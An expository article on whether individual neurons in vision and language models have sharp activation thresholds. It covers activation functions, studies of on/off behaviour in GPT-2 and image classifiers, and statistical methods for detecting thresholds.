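# Sharp Thresholds in the Activations of Individual Neurons

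## Neurons, activations and three kinds of threshold

An artificial neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a single number, called its activation. Researchers studying what a trained network has learned often begin with individual neurons. They collect the images or sentences that give a neuron its highest activations and describe what these have in common. This method works best if the neuron does the same thing at every level of activation, only more or less strongly, but some neurons reportedly don't. A neuron has a sharp threshold if something measurable about it, such as the kind of image it responds to or its effect on the model's answer, changes abruptly once its activation passes a certain level.

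The clearest sudden jump found so far occurs in models that process images and text together, where a few of the numbers representing a piece of an image grow to thousands of times the typical size. For ordinary neurons in vision models, there is less evidence, and most of it is indirect. It is also easy to misread because "threshold" can refer to three different measurements, and a neuron can have a threshold in one but not the others.

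### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight learned in training and adds up the products, usually along with a constant. The total is its pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed formula, called an activation function, to get its activation. One such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. ReLU leaves this unchanged. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its pre-activation is about −3.02 and its activation is 0. ReLU would also return 0 for a pre-activation of −0.01.

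A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, slides a small set of weights across the whole image to produce a map with one value per position. Feucht and Bau explain that some researchers call the unit that produces the whole map a neuron, while others call it a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in the map. If "neuron" means the whole channel, its activation for an image is one number computed from the map, such as the maximum or average.

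A transformer handles its input as a sequence of tokens (pieces of text, or patches of an image) and keeps a running vector for each one. Its blocks alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each token separately. The neurons sit in the middle of the MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard form, where h is the token's vector and f the activation function:

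MLP(h) = W₂ f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's incoming weights, and the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. Many newer language models use a gated version, which computes two weighted sums per neuron, applies the activation function to one and multiplies the result by the other. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can mean one dimension of any activation, and uses it to mean the number just before the MLP's outgoing weights are applied. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses the same definition.

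The running vector is the residual stream. Every attention and MLP block adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). A single neuron adds its activation times its fixed column of outgoing weights. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) likewise describes the activation as determining how much of the column enters the stream. Because the contribution is proportional to the activation, a neuron at 8 adds four times as much as the same neuron at 2, in the same direction, and this step cannot introduce an abrupt change.

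Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron in the last MLP layer has a linear effect on the model's final scores, if one ignores a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Neurons in earlier layers can have a nonlinear effect, because later blocks pass the sum through their own activation functions, which can turn a steady increase into a sudden one.

A channel is an individual dimension of the residual stream, not a neuron. Barez and colleagues attribute the difference to the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and so makes each neuron a meaningful unit. They say no such operation singles out the channels, so one could rotate all the stream's axes and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior.

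### Models that take in images and text

CLIP, the model behind much of the work on vision neurons, has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder produces a vector, and a linear projection puts both vectors in a shared space. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true matches and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors of sentences like "a photo of a dog". The scaled similarity is the logit, an answer's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. The image encoder can be a convolutional network or a transformer.

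LLaVA lets a language model answer questions about a picture. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took CLIP's image encoder, multiplied its output by a learned matrix so that each image feature had the size of a word embedding, and fed the result to the language model Vicuna along with the words of the question. For LLaVA-1.5, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. One picture then becomes 576 image tokens, a 24 × 24 grid, according to *Imp* (2024). According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the encoder has 24 layers and the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna has 32, and all of them contain neurons. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows that some neurons in such models respond to image tokens and hardly at all to text, some do the reverse, and some respond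 to the same concept in both.

### Three curves

Each meaning of "threshold" belongs to a different experiment.

| Curve | What the researcher varies | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Input response | The input, gradually | The neuron's activation |
| Concepts by activation range | The interval of activations under examination | Which concepts appear in the inputs that fall in it |
| Output response | The neuron's activation, set by hand | The model's output |

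A hypothetical neuron in the image encoder of a CLIP-like model has activations from 0 to 10 on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 2. Its activation is high when the photograph shows a dog.

Suppose we measure a neuron's input response by fading a photograph of an empty lawn into the same lawn with a dog on it, in a hundred steps. If the activation climbs evenly from 0 to 8, reaching 4 when the dog is half visible, the curve has no threshold. A neuron that stayed at 0 until the dog was 45% visible and reached 8 by 48% would have one.

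If we sort 100,000 unedited photographs by the activation they produce, we can measure the share of dogs in each narrow range of activation. That share might rise from one in ten at an activation of 4.8 to nine in ten at 5.2, with foxes, cats and shaggy rugs low in the scale and almost nothing but dogs high up. This is a sharp threshold, in the same neuron whose input response was gradual. The two results don't conflict, because ordinary photographs don't contain half-faded dogs, and whole dogs happen to land above 5 and foxes below it. Adding a few thousand pictures of wolves that land around 5 would blur the boundary without changing any weights in the network. The curve describes the neuron and the photo collection together, which is a real weakness if one wants to use it as evidence about the neuron alone.

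It matters here whether the neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which two unrelated concepts must both produce large activations, and intervening on those activations must change the model's behaviour for both. A neuron can respond to varied inputs without being polysemantic. OpenAI reported a neuron in CLIP that responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and Spider-Man in costume, which all share an obvious theme.

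Measuring the output response requires intervening on the neuron. In an activation sweep, the experimenter holds one photograph fixed, overwrites the neuron's activation with 0, then 0.5, then 1 and so on up to 10, and records the logit for "dog" each time. If the logit rises in a straight line, by 0.3 for every unit of activation, then the output doesn't change abruptly at 5, even though that is where the photographs switch from foxes to dogs.

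Suppose instead that the dog neuron affects the "dog" score only through two later ReLU neurons. The first starts to respond when the dog neuron's activation passes 6, and the second when it passes 6.4. The score adds six times the first neuron's activation and subtracts six times the second's. As the dog neuron's activation increases, the score is flat up to 6, rises by 2.4 between 6 and 6.4, and is flat again after that. The output response now has a sharp threshold, but the results for the fading lawn and the sorted photographs are exactly the same as before.

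The layers before a neuron determine its input response and the concepts in each activation range, while the layers after it determine how a given activation affects the output. No mathematical law links the two halves of the network. Training may well link them, because a boundary between foxes and dogs is useful to later layers, but one has to measure whether it has done so in a particular neuron.

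Measuring it takes a lot of computation. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) shifted one neuron's activation at a time in language models, over a range from −10 to +10 in steps of 0.2, and tracked the probability of the target word. That took 100 runs of the model for each combination of neuron, word and prompt, so the study sampled neurons at random. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) is interested in how much the correct answer's logit changes when one adds an amount δ to a neuron, but it estimates this change from a slope because the exact value would need a separate run for every neuron. A slope taken at one point treats the response as a straight line, so the estimate misses a threshold that lies further along.

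Ablation takes even less work. The researcher replaces a neuron's activation with zero or another fixed value, such as its average, and measures how the network's performance changes. In one experiment that Feucht and Bau describe, on a network that classifies scenes, removing a single "snow" unit cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. This is good evidence that the unit matters for ski resorts, but not evidence about thresholds, because an ablation compares only two points on the output response. If a photograph gives the dog neuron an activation of 8 and the researcher sets it to 0, the "dog" logit falls by 2.4 in both the straight-line version and the version with the step.

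The evidence from CLIP's finance neuron has a similar limitation. The neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and OpenAI could get the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making the neuron fire. But they did this by putting text in the picture, so other neurons presumably changed too. The experiment also compared only on and off, so it doesn't show how the classification changes as the neuron's activation increases.

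### How sharp is sharp

A usable definition has to put a number on "abruptly". Find the activation at which the response has completed 10% of its total change, and the one at which it has completed 90%, and divide the distance between them by the standard deviation s of the neuron's activation over ordinary inputs:

width = (a₉₀ − a₁₀) / s

The width is (5.2 − 4.8) / 2 = 0.2 for the share of dogs in the sorted photographs, and (9 − 1) / 2 = 4 for the straight-line output response, which runs from 0 to 10. At a width of 0.2, the change happens within a small fraction of the neuron's normal variation, so two fairly similar photographs can fall on opposite sides of it. At a width of 4, the change takes up most of the neuron's range, so calling any point in it a threshold would be arbitrary.

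The division by s is there because raw activations have no natural unit. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the model's behavior. It doubles the neuron's activations and the distances between them, but the ratio stays the same.

The width measure suits a response that moves in one direction and levels off. A straight line never levels off, so sweeping the dog neuron to 20 instead of 10 would double its width to 8. Anyone quoting a width should therefore quote the range as well. For the input response, the horizontal axis shows the change in the input rather than activation, so it makes sense to compare the width with the full extent of that change (3 steps out of 100 for the neuron that jumped).

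A threshold can also be narrow without being a jump. The S-shaped logistic curve 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − a₀))) goes from 10% to 90% over a distance of about 4.4/k. Dividing that distance by s = 2 gives a width of 0.2 when k is 11 and 4 when k is 0.55. The first curve is twenty times steeper, but both are smooth and pass through every intermediate value. Weighted sums and ReLU are continuous functions, and so is any chain of them, so in a network made of such parts a small enough step in a neuron's activation always produces a small step in the logits.

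This can be hard to see on a plot. A sweep in steps of 0.5 would show the rise between 6 and 6.4 as a jump from one point to the next, while steps of 0.02 would put about twenty points on the slope.

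## Activation functions and learned on/off behaviour

The activation function is the only step in a neuron's computation that isn't a weighted sum, so it is the obvious place to look for a threshold. ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into zero, so every ReLU neuron has a threshold at zero before training begins. Anyone who reports that a neuron "switches on" therefore has to explain what training added to that threshold.

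### Where the functions bend

With z for the pre-activation, ReLU is

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The graph of the rectified linear unit (ReLU) consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. The slope jumps from 0 to 1 there, but the output is continuous, unlike that of a step function, which returns 0 below zero and 1 above it. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) notes that the earliest artificial neurons used binary threshold units, which compute a step function.

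Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a smooth alternative to ReLU:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. The activation is about 2.996 at z = 3 and about −0.004 at z = −3, so far from zero GELU is almost the same as ReLU. In between, it dips to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and then rises through zero with a slope of one half. The bend is spread over a range of z values. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the second derivative as φ(z)(2 − z²), where φ is the standard normal density. This is positive between −√2 and √2 (about ±1.41) and largest at zero, so the curve bends upward throughout that interval and slightly downward outside it.

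*Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of activation functions, gives z · σ(1.702z) as an approximation to GELU that takes less computation, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Without the 1.702, the function is called SiLU or Swish, and it curves upward over a wider range, from about −2.4 to 2.4.

SwiGLU is a gated design that uses Swish. Shazeer defined it in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and the language models PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen adopted it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). With g (the gate) and u (the value) for a gated neuron's two weighted sums, the activation is

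a = g · σ(g) · u

A SwiGLU neuron's activation is nonlinear in the gate input g, but linear in u when g is fixed. If g and u are both large and both double, the activation roughly quadruples, so SwiGLU neurons may amplify the massive activations in vision-language models. It is also harder to say when such a neuron is "on", because its activation can be zero or negative while the gate is open. With g = 5, for example, the activation is zero when u = 0 and about −10 when u = −2.

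### Built-in and learned thresholds

ReLU's bend marks the boundary between zero and non-zero activation, which is usually what people mean by "off" and "on". It is not a sharp threshold in the sense of a narrow 10-to-90% width, because the activation rises gradually after the bend. If z rises from −10 to 10, the activation goes from 0 to 10, completing 10% of that change at z = 1 and 90% at z = 9, so the 10-to-90% width is 40% of the sweep.

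The designer chooses the pre-activation value at which a neuron switches on, but training determines which inputs exceed it. If training gives a dog neuron a constant of −5, the weighted input from earlier layers has to exceed 5 before the neuron responds. Every trained neuron has a learned boundary in this weak sense, so finding one is not a new result.

It would be more interesting to find that a neuron's activations rarely fall near the bend, so that the inputs form two separate clumps. It would also be interesting if several neurons coordinated their on and off states, or if later layers responded to whether a neuron was on and ignored how strongly. None of these findings implies the others. (Some sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break activations down into simpler features, make the cut-off itself a trained parameter, but that is a property of the tool.)

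### Binary routing in GPT-2

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) gives the most detailed recent argument for learned on/off behaviour. It studies GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 3,072 GELU neurons in its MLP. The main results come from Layer 11, the last layer (counting from 0), and use 500,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a standard collection of English text. Balogh counted a neuron as firing if its activation exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to a pre-activation of about 0.18.

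Balogh claims that the on/off states of neurons determine which tokens need substantial nonlinear processing from the MLP, while the sizes of the activations carry the signal itself. He calls this binary routing. To look for the neurons responsible, he fitted the best linear map from the MLP's input to its output and measured how far the true output for each token departed from that map. He classed the quarter of tokens with the smallest departures as almost linear and the 5% with the largest as highly nonlinear.

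Seven neurons, which Balogh calls consensus neurons, fired on 75 to 99% of the near-linear tokens but on only 16 to 26% of the highly nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123 (N2123), which he calls an exception handler, did the reverse, firing on 0.4% of the near-linear tokens and 80.7% of the highly nonlinear ones. He then sorted all the tokens by how many consensus neurons fired. In a separate experiment, he set the whole output of the Layer 11 MLP to zero and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.

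| Consensus neurons firing | Share of tokens | N2123 fires on | Average size of MLP output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 | 14.7% |
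| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 | 10.1% |

The MLP clearly matters more when the consensus neurons are silent. The last two columns of the table decline step by step, with no break between the two ends, which Balogh describes as two regimes.

To argue that training produced this structure, Balogh first counts how often two neurons fire together. N2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens and N2, one of the consensus neurons, on 78.3%. If they fired independently, they would fire together on 0.113 × 0.783 = 8.85% of tokens, or about 44,200 out of 500,000. Balogh observed 18,259, 59% fewer. GELU acts on each neuron separately, so it can't make one neuron fire less often when another fires. The shortfall must come from the learned weights and the text they are applied to.

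Balogh goes further and calls the relationship "a hard IF/ELSE", with 95.7% exclusivity, meaning that only one of the two neurons fires on 95.7% of the tokens where at least one does. Two independent neurons with the same firing rates would reach about 89%, because N2123 is off most of the time. In a real if/else the two neurons would never fire together, but N2 fires on 18,259 of the roughly 56,500 tokens where N2123 fires, nearly a third.

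Balogh concedes part of this. In 1,000 trials with randomly chosen neurons (seven that fire often and one that fires rarely), 220 groups had higher exclusivity than the real group. The range in the third column of the table is better evidence, at 94 percentage points compared with 53.5 for the best random group. But this comparison also favours the real group, because he picked N2123 and the consensus neurons for shifting most, and in opposite directions, between near-linear and highly nonlinear tokens. Neurons picked that way should beat random ones. A fairer control would also search for the most extreme neurons in each comparison. His check on an untrained GPT-2 has the same gap, because he again reports figures for N2123, which fires on about 78% of tokens in that model regardless of whether the other seven fire.

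### What is lost by ignoring size

Even if N2 and N2123 tend not to fire together because of training, the size of an activation could still matter. If N2 has an activation of 0.2 on one token and 2 on another, it counts as on for both, but it adds ten times as much to the residual stream on the second. Counting joint firings can't show whether later computation depends on that difference.

Balogh tested this with eight neurons, only one of which is a consensus neuron. He used logistic regression to predict whether a token was in the most nonlinear quarter, from either the neurons' on/off states or their activations. The on/off states gave 79.2% accuracy and the activations 78.8%, so he concludes that ignoring size loses essentially nothing for the routing decision. But always predicting "no" would be right about 75% of the time. Both versions are only about four points better than that,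 so their similar accuracy is weak evidence that the on/off states and activations contain the same information. Logistic regression can also only add up the activations with fixed weights. A classifier that can learn cut-offs could recover the on/off states from the activations, and so could do at least as well with the activations as with the on/off states.

The second half of the test, which measured how well each predicted the size of the MLP's output, gave a clearer result: the on/off states explained 22% of the variation and the activations explained 36%. Balogh accepts that the size of the activations matters here, and says it reflects how large a correction the MLP applies. He therefore describes binary routing of continuous signals rather than claiming that the MLP is a switching circuit.

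Balogh repeated his analysis with other cut-offs to check that the choice of 0.1 wasn't critical. The seven consensus neurons fired on an average of 74.5% of tokens with a cut-off of 0.1, 50.9% with 0.5, and 23.4% with 1. A typical consensus neuron therefore has an activation between 0.1 and 1 on about half of all tokens. Those activations correspond to pre-activations between about 0.18 and 1.14, well inside the range where GELU is still bending. If these neurons had two states, few activations would fall in the middle, and moving the cut-off would hardly change the count. For these seven neurons, the results are evidence against Balogh's suggestion that the trained network "exploits the flat regions, not the transition zone".

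He also cites the poor fit of smooth curves as evidence of switches. Polynomials of degree 2 to 7 explained at most 6% of the variation in the nonlinear part of Layer 9's output and 26% in Layer 11's. This rules out a simple polynomial, but low-degree polynomials could fit a function made of thousands of gentle bends just as poorly as one made of switches.

N2123 itself has very little effect. Setting it to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every level of consensus, and forcing it on when all the others agreed had no measurable effect. Balogh compares it to a display of the vote count, which could be removed without changing the election. N2123's activation therefore gives some information about the state of the layer, but on this measure it has no output response that could show a threshold.

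It is unclear how far this extends beyond one small model. Even within GPT-2 Small, Layers 4 to 6 lack this structure. Balogh didn't find it in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but he looked at neurons with the same index numbers, which are unrelated and have different weights. He did not test any SwiGLU models. He also suggests that narrow layers may have to switch sharply because they lack room for anything smoother, in which case the pattern would fade in bigger models.

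### On/off patterns in image classifiers

Researchers working on vision asked a similar question earlier. *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (Davel, Theunissen and colleagues, 2020) writes ReLU as z · T(z), where T(z) is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It treats T as a discrete system that records only which neurons are on, and z as a continuous system that records how strongly each one responds.

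To compare the two, they trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), then built three classifiers from each hidden layer. The discrete classifier used only the share of each class's training images that turned a neuron on. The continuous classifier used the distribution of the neuron's pre-activations for each class. The combined classifier used the discrete estimate for neurons that were off and the continuous estimate for neurons that were on. All three multiplied the probabilities across the layer's neurons, as if the neurons were independent.

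In the first layer, the combined classifier was the most accurate. In the later layers, the three classifiers were almost equally accurate, and by the end of training they matched or slightly outperformed the network itself. The on/off patterns also became simpler with depth. In the first two layers, almost every one of the about 1,000 test images in each class had its own pattern. In the last layers of sufficiently large networks, nearly all images of a class shared one. Replacing ReLU with a sigmoid (an S-shaped function with no kink) and counting a neuron as on when its output was above 0.5 gave similar results, except that the continuous classifier was slightly more accurate in the deeper layers.

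The on/off patterns in those late layers are enough to identify the class, and so are the pre-activations. The experiment can't show which of them the network relies on, because Davel and colleagues read information out of the network without changing anything in it.

In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split every activation into its sign and its magnitude. For a ReLU neuron, the sign is whether the neuron is on or off. The same split works for GELU and SiLU, whose outputs are negative when the pre-activation is. They trained 540 networks, including residual networks and vision transformers, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs. They classified each test image by finding the training images with the most similar signs in the last hidden layer. This was about as accurate as the full model in wide and deep networks, but noticeably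 less accurate in narrow or shallow ones.

They then flipped the signs of a random 20% of neurons in every layer, and accuracy fell to about chance. In another test, they kept the signs and replaced every magnitude with random noise. A residual network on CIFAR-10 still reached 93 to 95% accuracy, but fully connected networks lost about 36 percentage points with ReLU, 34 with GELU and 32 with SiLU.

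The two tests don't disturb the network equally. After randomising the magnitudes, the researchers restored the correct sign of every neuron at every layer, so the noise could never push a later neuron across zero. They did this to isolate the signs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when activations change in size and the signs aren't corrected. Flipping a sign can also disturb the network more than randomising a magnitude. It turns a ReLU activation of 8 into −8, which no ReLU neuron can produce, while the noise would typically turn it into something near 0.8.

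In their explanation, Göring and colleagues replace each magnitude in the last layer with its average for the neuron's current sign, which splits a logit into a part that depends only on signs and a remainder. If 100 neurons each raise the right answer's logit by 1, give or take an independent 0.5 depending on the size of the activation, the total is 100, give or take 5. With 10,000 neurons it is 10,000, give or take 50, so the variation falls from 5% of the total to 0.5%. The differences in size average out across the layer, even though each neuron's effect on the logit is still strictly proportional to its activation. A network can therefore classify images by its on/off pattern even if no neuron in that layer has a sharp threshold in its output response.

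Other researchers have built the switching in. Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, gave each unit the activation function

f(y) = min(max(ky + 0.5, 0), 1)

where y is the unit's input. This is a ramp from 0 to 1 with a width of 1/k. Training rewarded a larger k, so the ramp became steeper, and after training they replaced it with a true step. With only the last feature layer made binary, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.8%, against 75.4% for an ordinary ReLU network. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, it was 56.1% against 56.7%. Making every layer binary cost more, about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and, counting an answer as right if it was among the top five guesses, 9.5 on ImageNet.

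Some of the resulting units were on for every image of certain classes and off for every image of others. One separated animals from man-made objects, and another separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles, while some had no obvious theme. These thresholds are sharp and meaningful, but they were produced by the training method. When Wu and colleagues reduced the last feature layer of the ordinary ReLU network to on and off values, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 75.4% to 38.0%, and retraining the final classifier raised it only to 62.4%. On ImageNet, the drop before retraining was just 3 points. Ordinary networks evidently differ a good deal in how much they depend on the size of their activations.

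In *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) did much the same with newer architectures. They trained the last feature layer with a smooth approximation of a step function, then replaced it with a true step. Across two kinds of residual network and a vision transformer, tested on four image datasets, the binary version lost at most 0.3 points of accuracy and was sometimes more accurate.

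Park and colleagues also checked whether ordinary neurons behave like the trained binary ones. They recorded how often each unit was on for pictures of deer in CIFAR-10. Most of the binary units were on for nearly all deer or for nearly none. The neurons of an ordinary residual network showed no such split when their activations were converted to on and off, with each cut-off chosen to match the binary network's overall share of ones. Davel and colleagues, by contrast, found all-or-nothing behaviour in the late layers of small fully connected networks. The architecture may explain the difference, and so may the cut-offs, which Park and colleagues did not place at zero.

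## How thresholds are detected

Researchers use "threshold" both for a cut-off they choose and for an abrupt change they find in the data. They can set a cut-off for any neuron, but showing that a particular neuron's activations change abruptly requires a statistical method and a way to rule out a smooth curve.

### Cut-offs that researchers choose

The best-known chosen cut-off comes from Network Dissection, a method for labelling the neurons of convolutional networks with concepts such as "horse" or "lamp". Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, ran each network on a large set of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. They pooled the values in each neuron's map over all positions and all images, and found the level T that only 0.5% of them exceed:

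P(a > T) = 0.005

Bau and colleagues then stretched the neuron's map to the size of the image, marked every pixel where the map reached T, and scored how well the marked pixels matched each concept. The score is the number of pixels in both the marks and the concept, divided by the number in either. If the marks cover 300 pixels, the lamps cover 200 and the two share 100, the score is 100/(300 + 200 − 100) = 0.25. They called a neuron a detector if its score over the whole image set exceeded 0.04, and labelled it with its best-scoring concept.

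This method gives every neuron a T, even if its response is perfectly gradual. If T is 3 for one neuron and 30 for another, their activations have different spreads, but there may be no sharp change in response at either value.

The choice of cut-off affects the labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, reports that a cut-off tighter than 0.5% identifies fewer objects, while a looser one matches neurons with colours, textures and large regions. Later work from the same line of research used the top 1% instead, according to Feucht and Bau. At 0.5%, one neuron matched paintings and another matched horses, but at looser cut-offs both also matched the colour brown. These examples suggest that a neuron's apparent concept can depend on the activation range. But a looser cut-off includes everything above the tighter one, so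 comparing the two can't show whether anything changes abruptly between them.

### Two peaks in recorded activations

One way to look for a threshold is to record a neuron's activations on many ordinary inputs and plot a histogram. If the neuron is usually clearly off or clearly on, the histogram has two peaks with a gap between them.

Hartigan's dip test measures how far the data depart from a single peak. *Sparse clusterability* defines the dip as the largest difference, across all levels, between the share of values below a level and the same share under the closest-fitting single-peaked distribution. The test misses groups that lie close together. When *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* simulated two bell curves of 15,500 points each, the result typically became statistically significant only once the curves were about 2.4 standard deviations apart.

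Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, discuss a quicker measure called the bimodality coefficient. For a large sample it is approximately

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

The bimodality coefficient is calculated from a distribution's skewness, which measures how lopsided it is, and its kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are. A flat distribution has a coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.555, and researchers treat anything higher as a sign of two peaks. Pfister and colleagues show that a lopsided distribution with one peak can also have a coefficient above 0.555.

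This is a serious problem for ReLU neurons, whose activations are often lopsided. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations form one bell curve centred on zero. ReLU turns the lower half into exact zeros and leaves the upper half unchanged, so the activations have a single peak at zero and a tail to the right. Their skewness is about 1.64 and their kurtosis about 5.41, which gives a coefficient of 0.68. The measure would wrongly indicate two peaks, so it is safer to test the pre-activations.

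A mixture model treats the values as draws from two bell curves and estimates the centre, spread and share of each. *Interpretable single-cell factor decomposition using sciRED* applies this method to data from individual cells and measures the separation as δ = (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ, the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The researcher then checks whether two curves fit better than one after a penalty for the extra parameters. Lopsided data are a problem here too, because two bell curves can fit a single lopsided peak better than one can. Pfister and colleagues recommend using the bimodality coefficient together with the dip test, and inferring two peaks mainly when the results agree.

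Even two real peaks may not come from a threshold in the neuron. If half the photographs contain a dog and the neuron's activation is exactly proportional to the amount of dog visible, the activations will still form two peaks, because few photographs show an intermediate amount. A histogram also doesn't show the output response.

### Fitting lines that bend

To study the output response, the researcher pairs each activation set in a sweep with the output that followed. Threshold regression fits formulas with a switching point e to these pairs. *chngpt* (Fong, Huang and colleagues, 2017), a paper on software developed with vaccine studies in mind, distinguishes four such formulas. In the table, a is the activation and y is the output. I(a > e) is 1 when a is above e and 0 otherwise, and (a − e)₊ is a − e when a is above e and 0 otherwise, which is the shape of ReLU.

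| Model | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Step | y = α + βI(a > e) | Flat, then a jump, then flat |
| Hinge | y = α + β(a − e)₊ | Flat, then sloping |
| Segmented | y = α + γa + β(a − e)₊ | Two slopes that meet |
| "Stegmented" | y = α + γa + β₁(a − e)₊ + β₂I(a > e) | Two slopes with a jump between them |

For a fixed e, each formula is an ordinary regression, so one can try many values of e and keep the one that gives the smallest squared error. *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* uses the same search to date changes in behaviour and brain activity during learning. The search skips the first and last trials so that there are data on both sides of the bend.

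A high correlation between a neuron's activation and its effect doesn't rule out a threshold. Suppose a sweep sets a neuron to 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, and the effects on a logit are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The neuron has no effect up to 4, but the best straight line, y = a − 1.78, where a is the activation, still has a correlation of 0.89 with the data. Its R² is 0.79, so it accounts for 79% of the variation in the effect. The straight line leaves a squared error of 15.6. A hinge, which is flat up to a chosen point and then slopes, leaves 7.8 if placed at 2, 3.0 at 3, 0 at 4 and 4.4 at 5. Plotting the straight line's errors would also reveal the threshold, because the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle.

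This effect takes 40% of the sweep to go from 10% to 90% of its total, so, like the bend in ReLU, it is not a sharp threshold.

The underlying curve has no jump, but a researcher who fitted only a straight line and a step would infer one, because the best step, between 5 and 6, has an R² of 0.85 and fits better than the straight line. Goodness of fit alone often can't identify the right formula. For example, *Properties of Neurons in External Globus Pallidus Can Support Optimal Action Selection* reports that a mixture of a straight line and a logarithm described how single brain neurons respond to current with an average R² above 0.99, and that a power function did equally well.

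Searching for e also makes chance findings more likely, because one of hundreds of candidate values will usually improve the fit a little. Fong and colleagues calculate the improvement at every candidate and compare the largest with how large it would tend to be if there were no threshold. In simulations with 250 observations and no threshold, this test wrongly found one about 5.5% of the time for the step and hinge models and 7.3% for the stegmented model, close to the intended 5%.

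### Change points

Change-point methods come from the study of time series. Toutounji and Durstewitz (2018), in *Detecting Multiple Change Points Using Adaptive Regression Splines*, applied one to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of rats that were learning a new rule. The method subtracts the overall average from each value and keeps a running total of the results. For five 0s followed by five 2.4s, the average is 1.2, so the running total falls in steps of 1.2 to −6, then climbs back to 0. The jump in the data appears as a corner in the running total. To find several jumps, the method first adds more corners than it needs, then drops those that contribute least and tests the rest against shuffled data.

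Applying this method to an activation sweep requires ordering the outputs by activation instead of time. However, the method assumes that the output is flat between jumps. If the outputs rise steadily from 1 to 10, the running total is furthest from zero at the fifth value, where it reaches −12.5, so the basic version of the method puts a jump in the middle. It then checks the jump by subtracting it and shuffling what remains. No shuffle can take the total further than 6 from zero, so the test wrongly confirms the jump. The segmented and stegmented models avoid this mistake because they allow the output to slope on both sides of the switching point.

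### Logistic fits

If the output levels off at both ends of a sweep, a logistic curve gives the width of the change directly:

y = y₀ + R / (1 + e^(−k(a − a₀)))

Here e is Euler's number, y₀ is the starting level, R is the total rise, a₀ is the midpoint and k is the steepness. The distance over which the curve goes from 10% to 90% of its rise is again about 4.4/k.

Hearing researchers fit similar curves to single neurons, with loudness on the horizontal axis. The curve for one neuron in *Distinct inhibitory neurons differently shape neuronal codes for sound intensity* has a midpoint of 60 decibels and a width of 5. *Objective Estimation of Sensory Thresholds Based on Neurophysiological Parameters* fits the same kind of data with a flat line, a slope and another flat line, added to the neuron's firing rate in silence. These are input responses, but the fitting works the same way for an output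 response.

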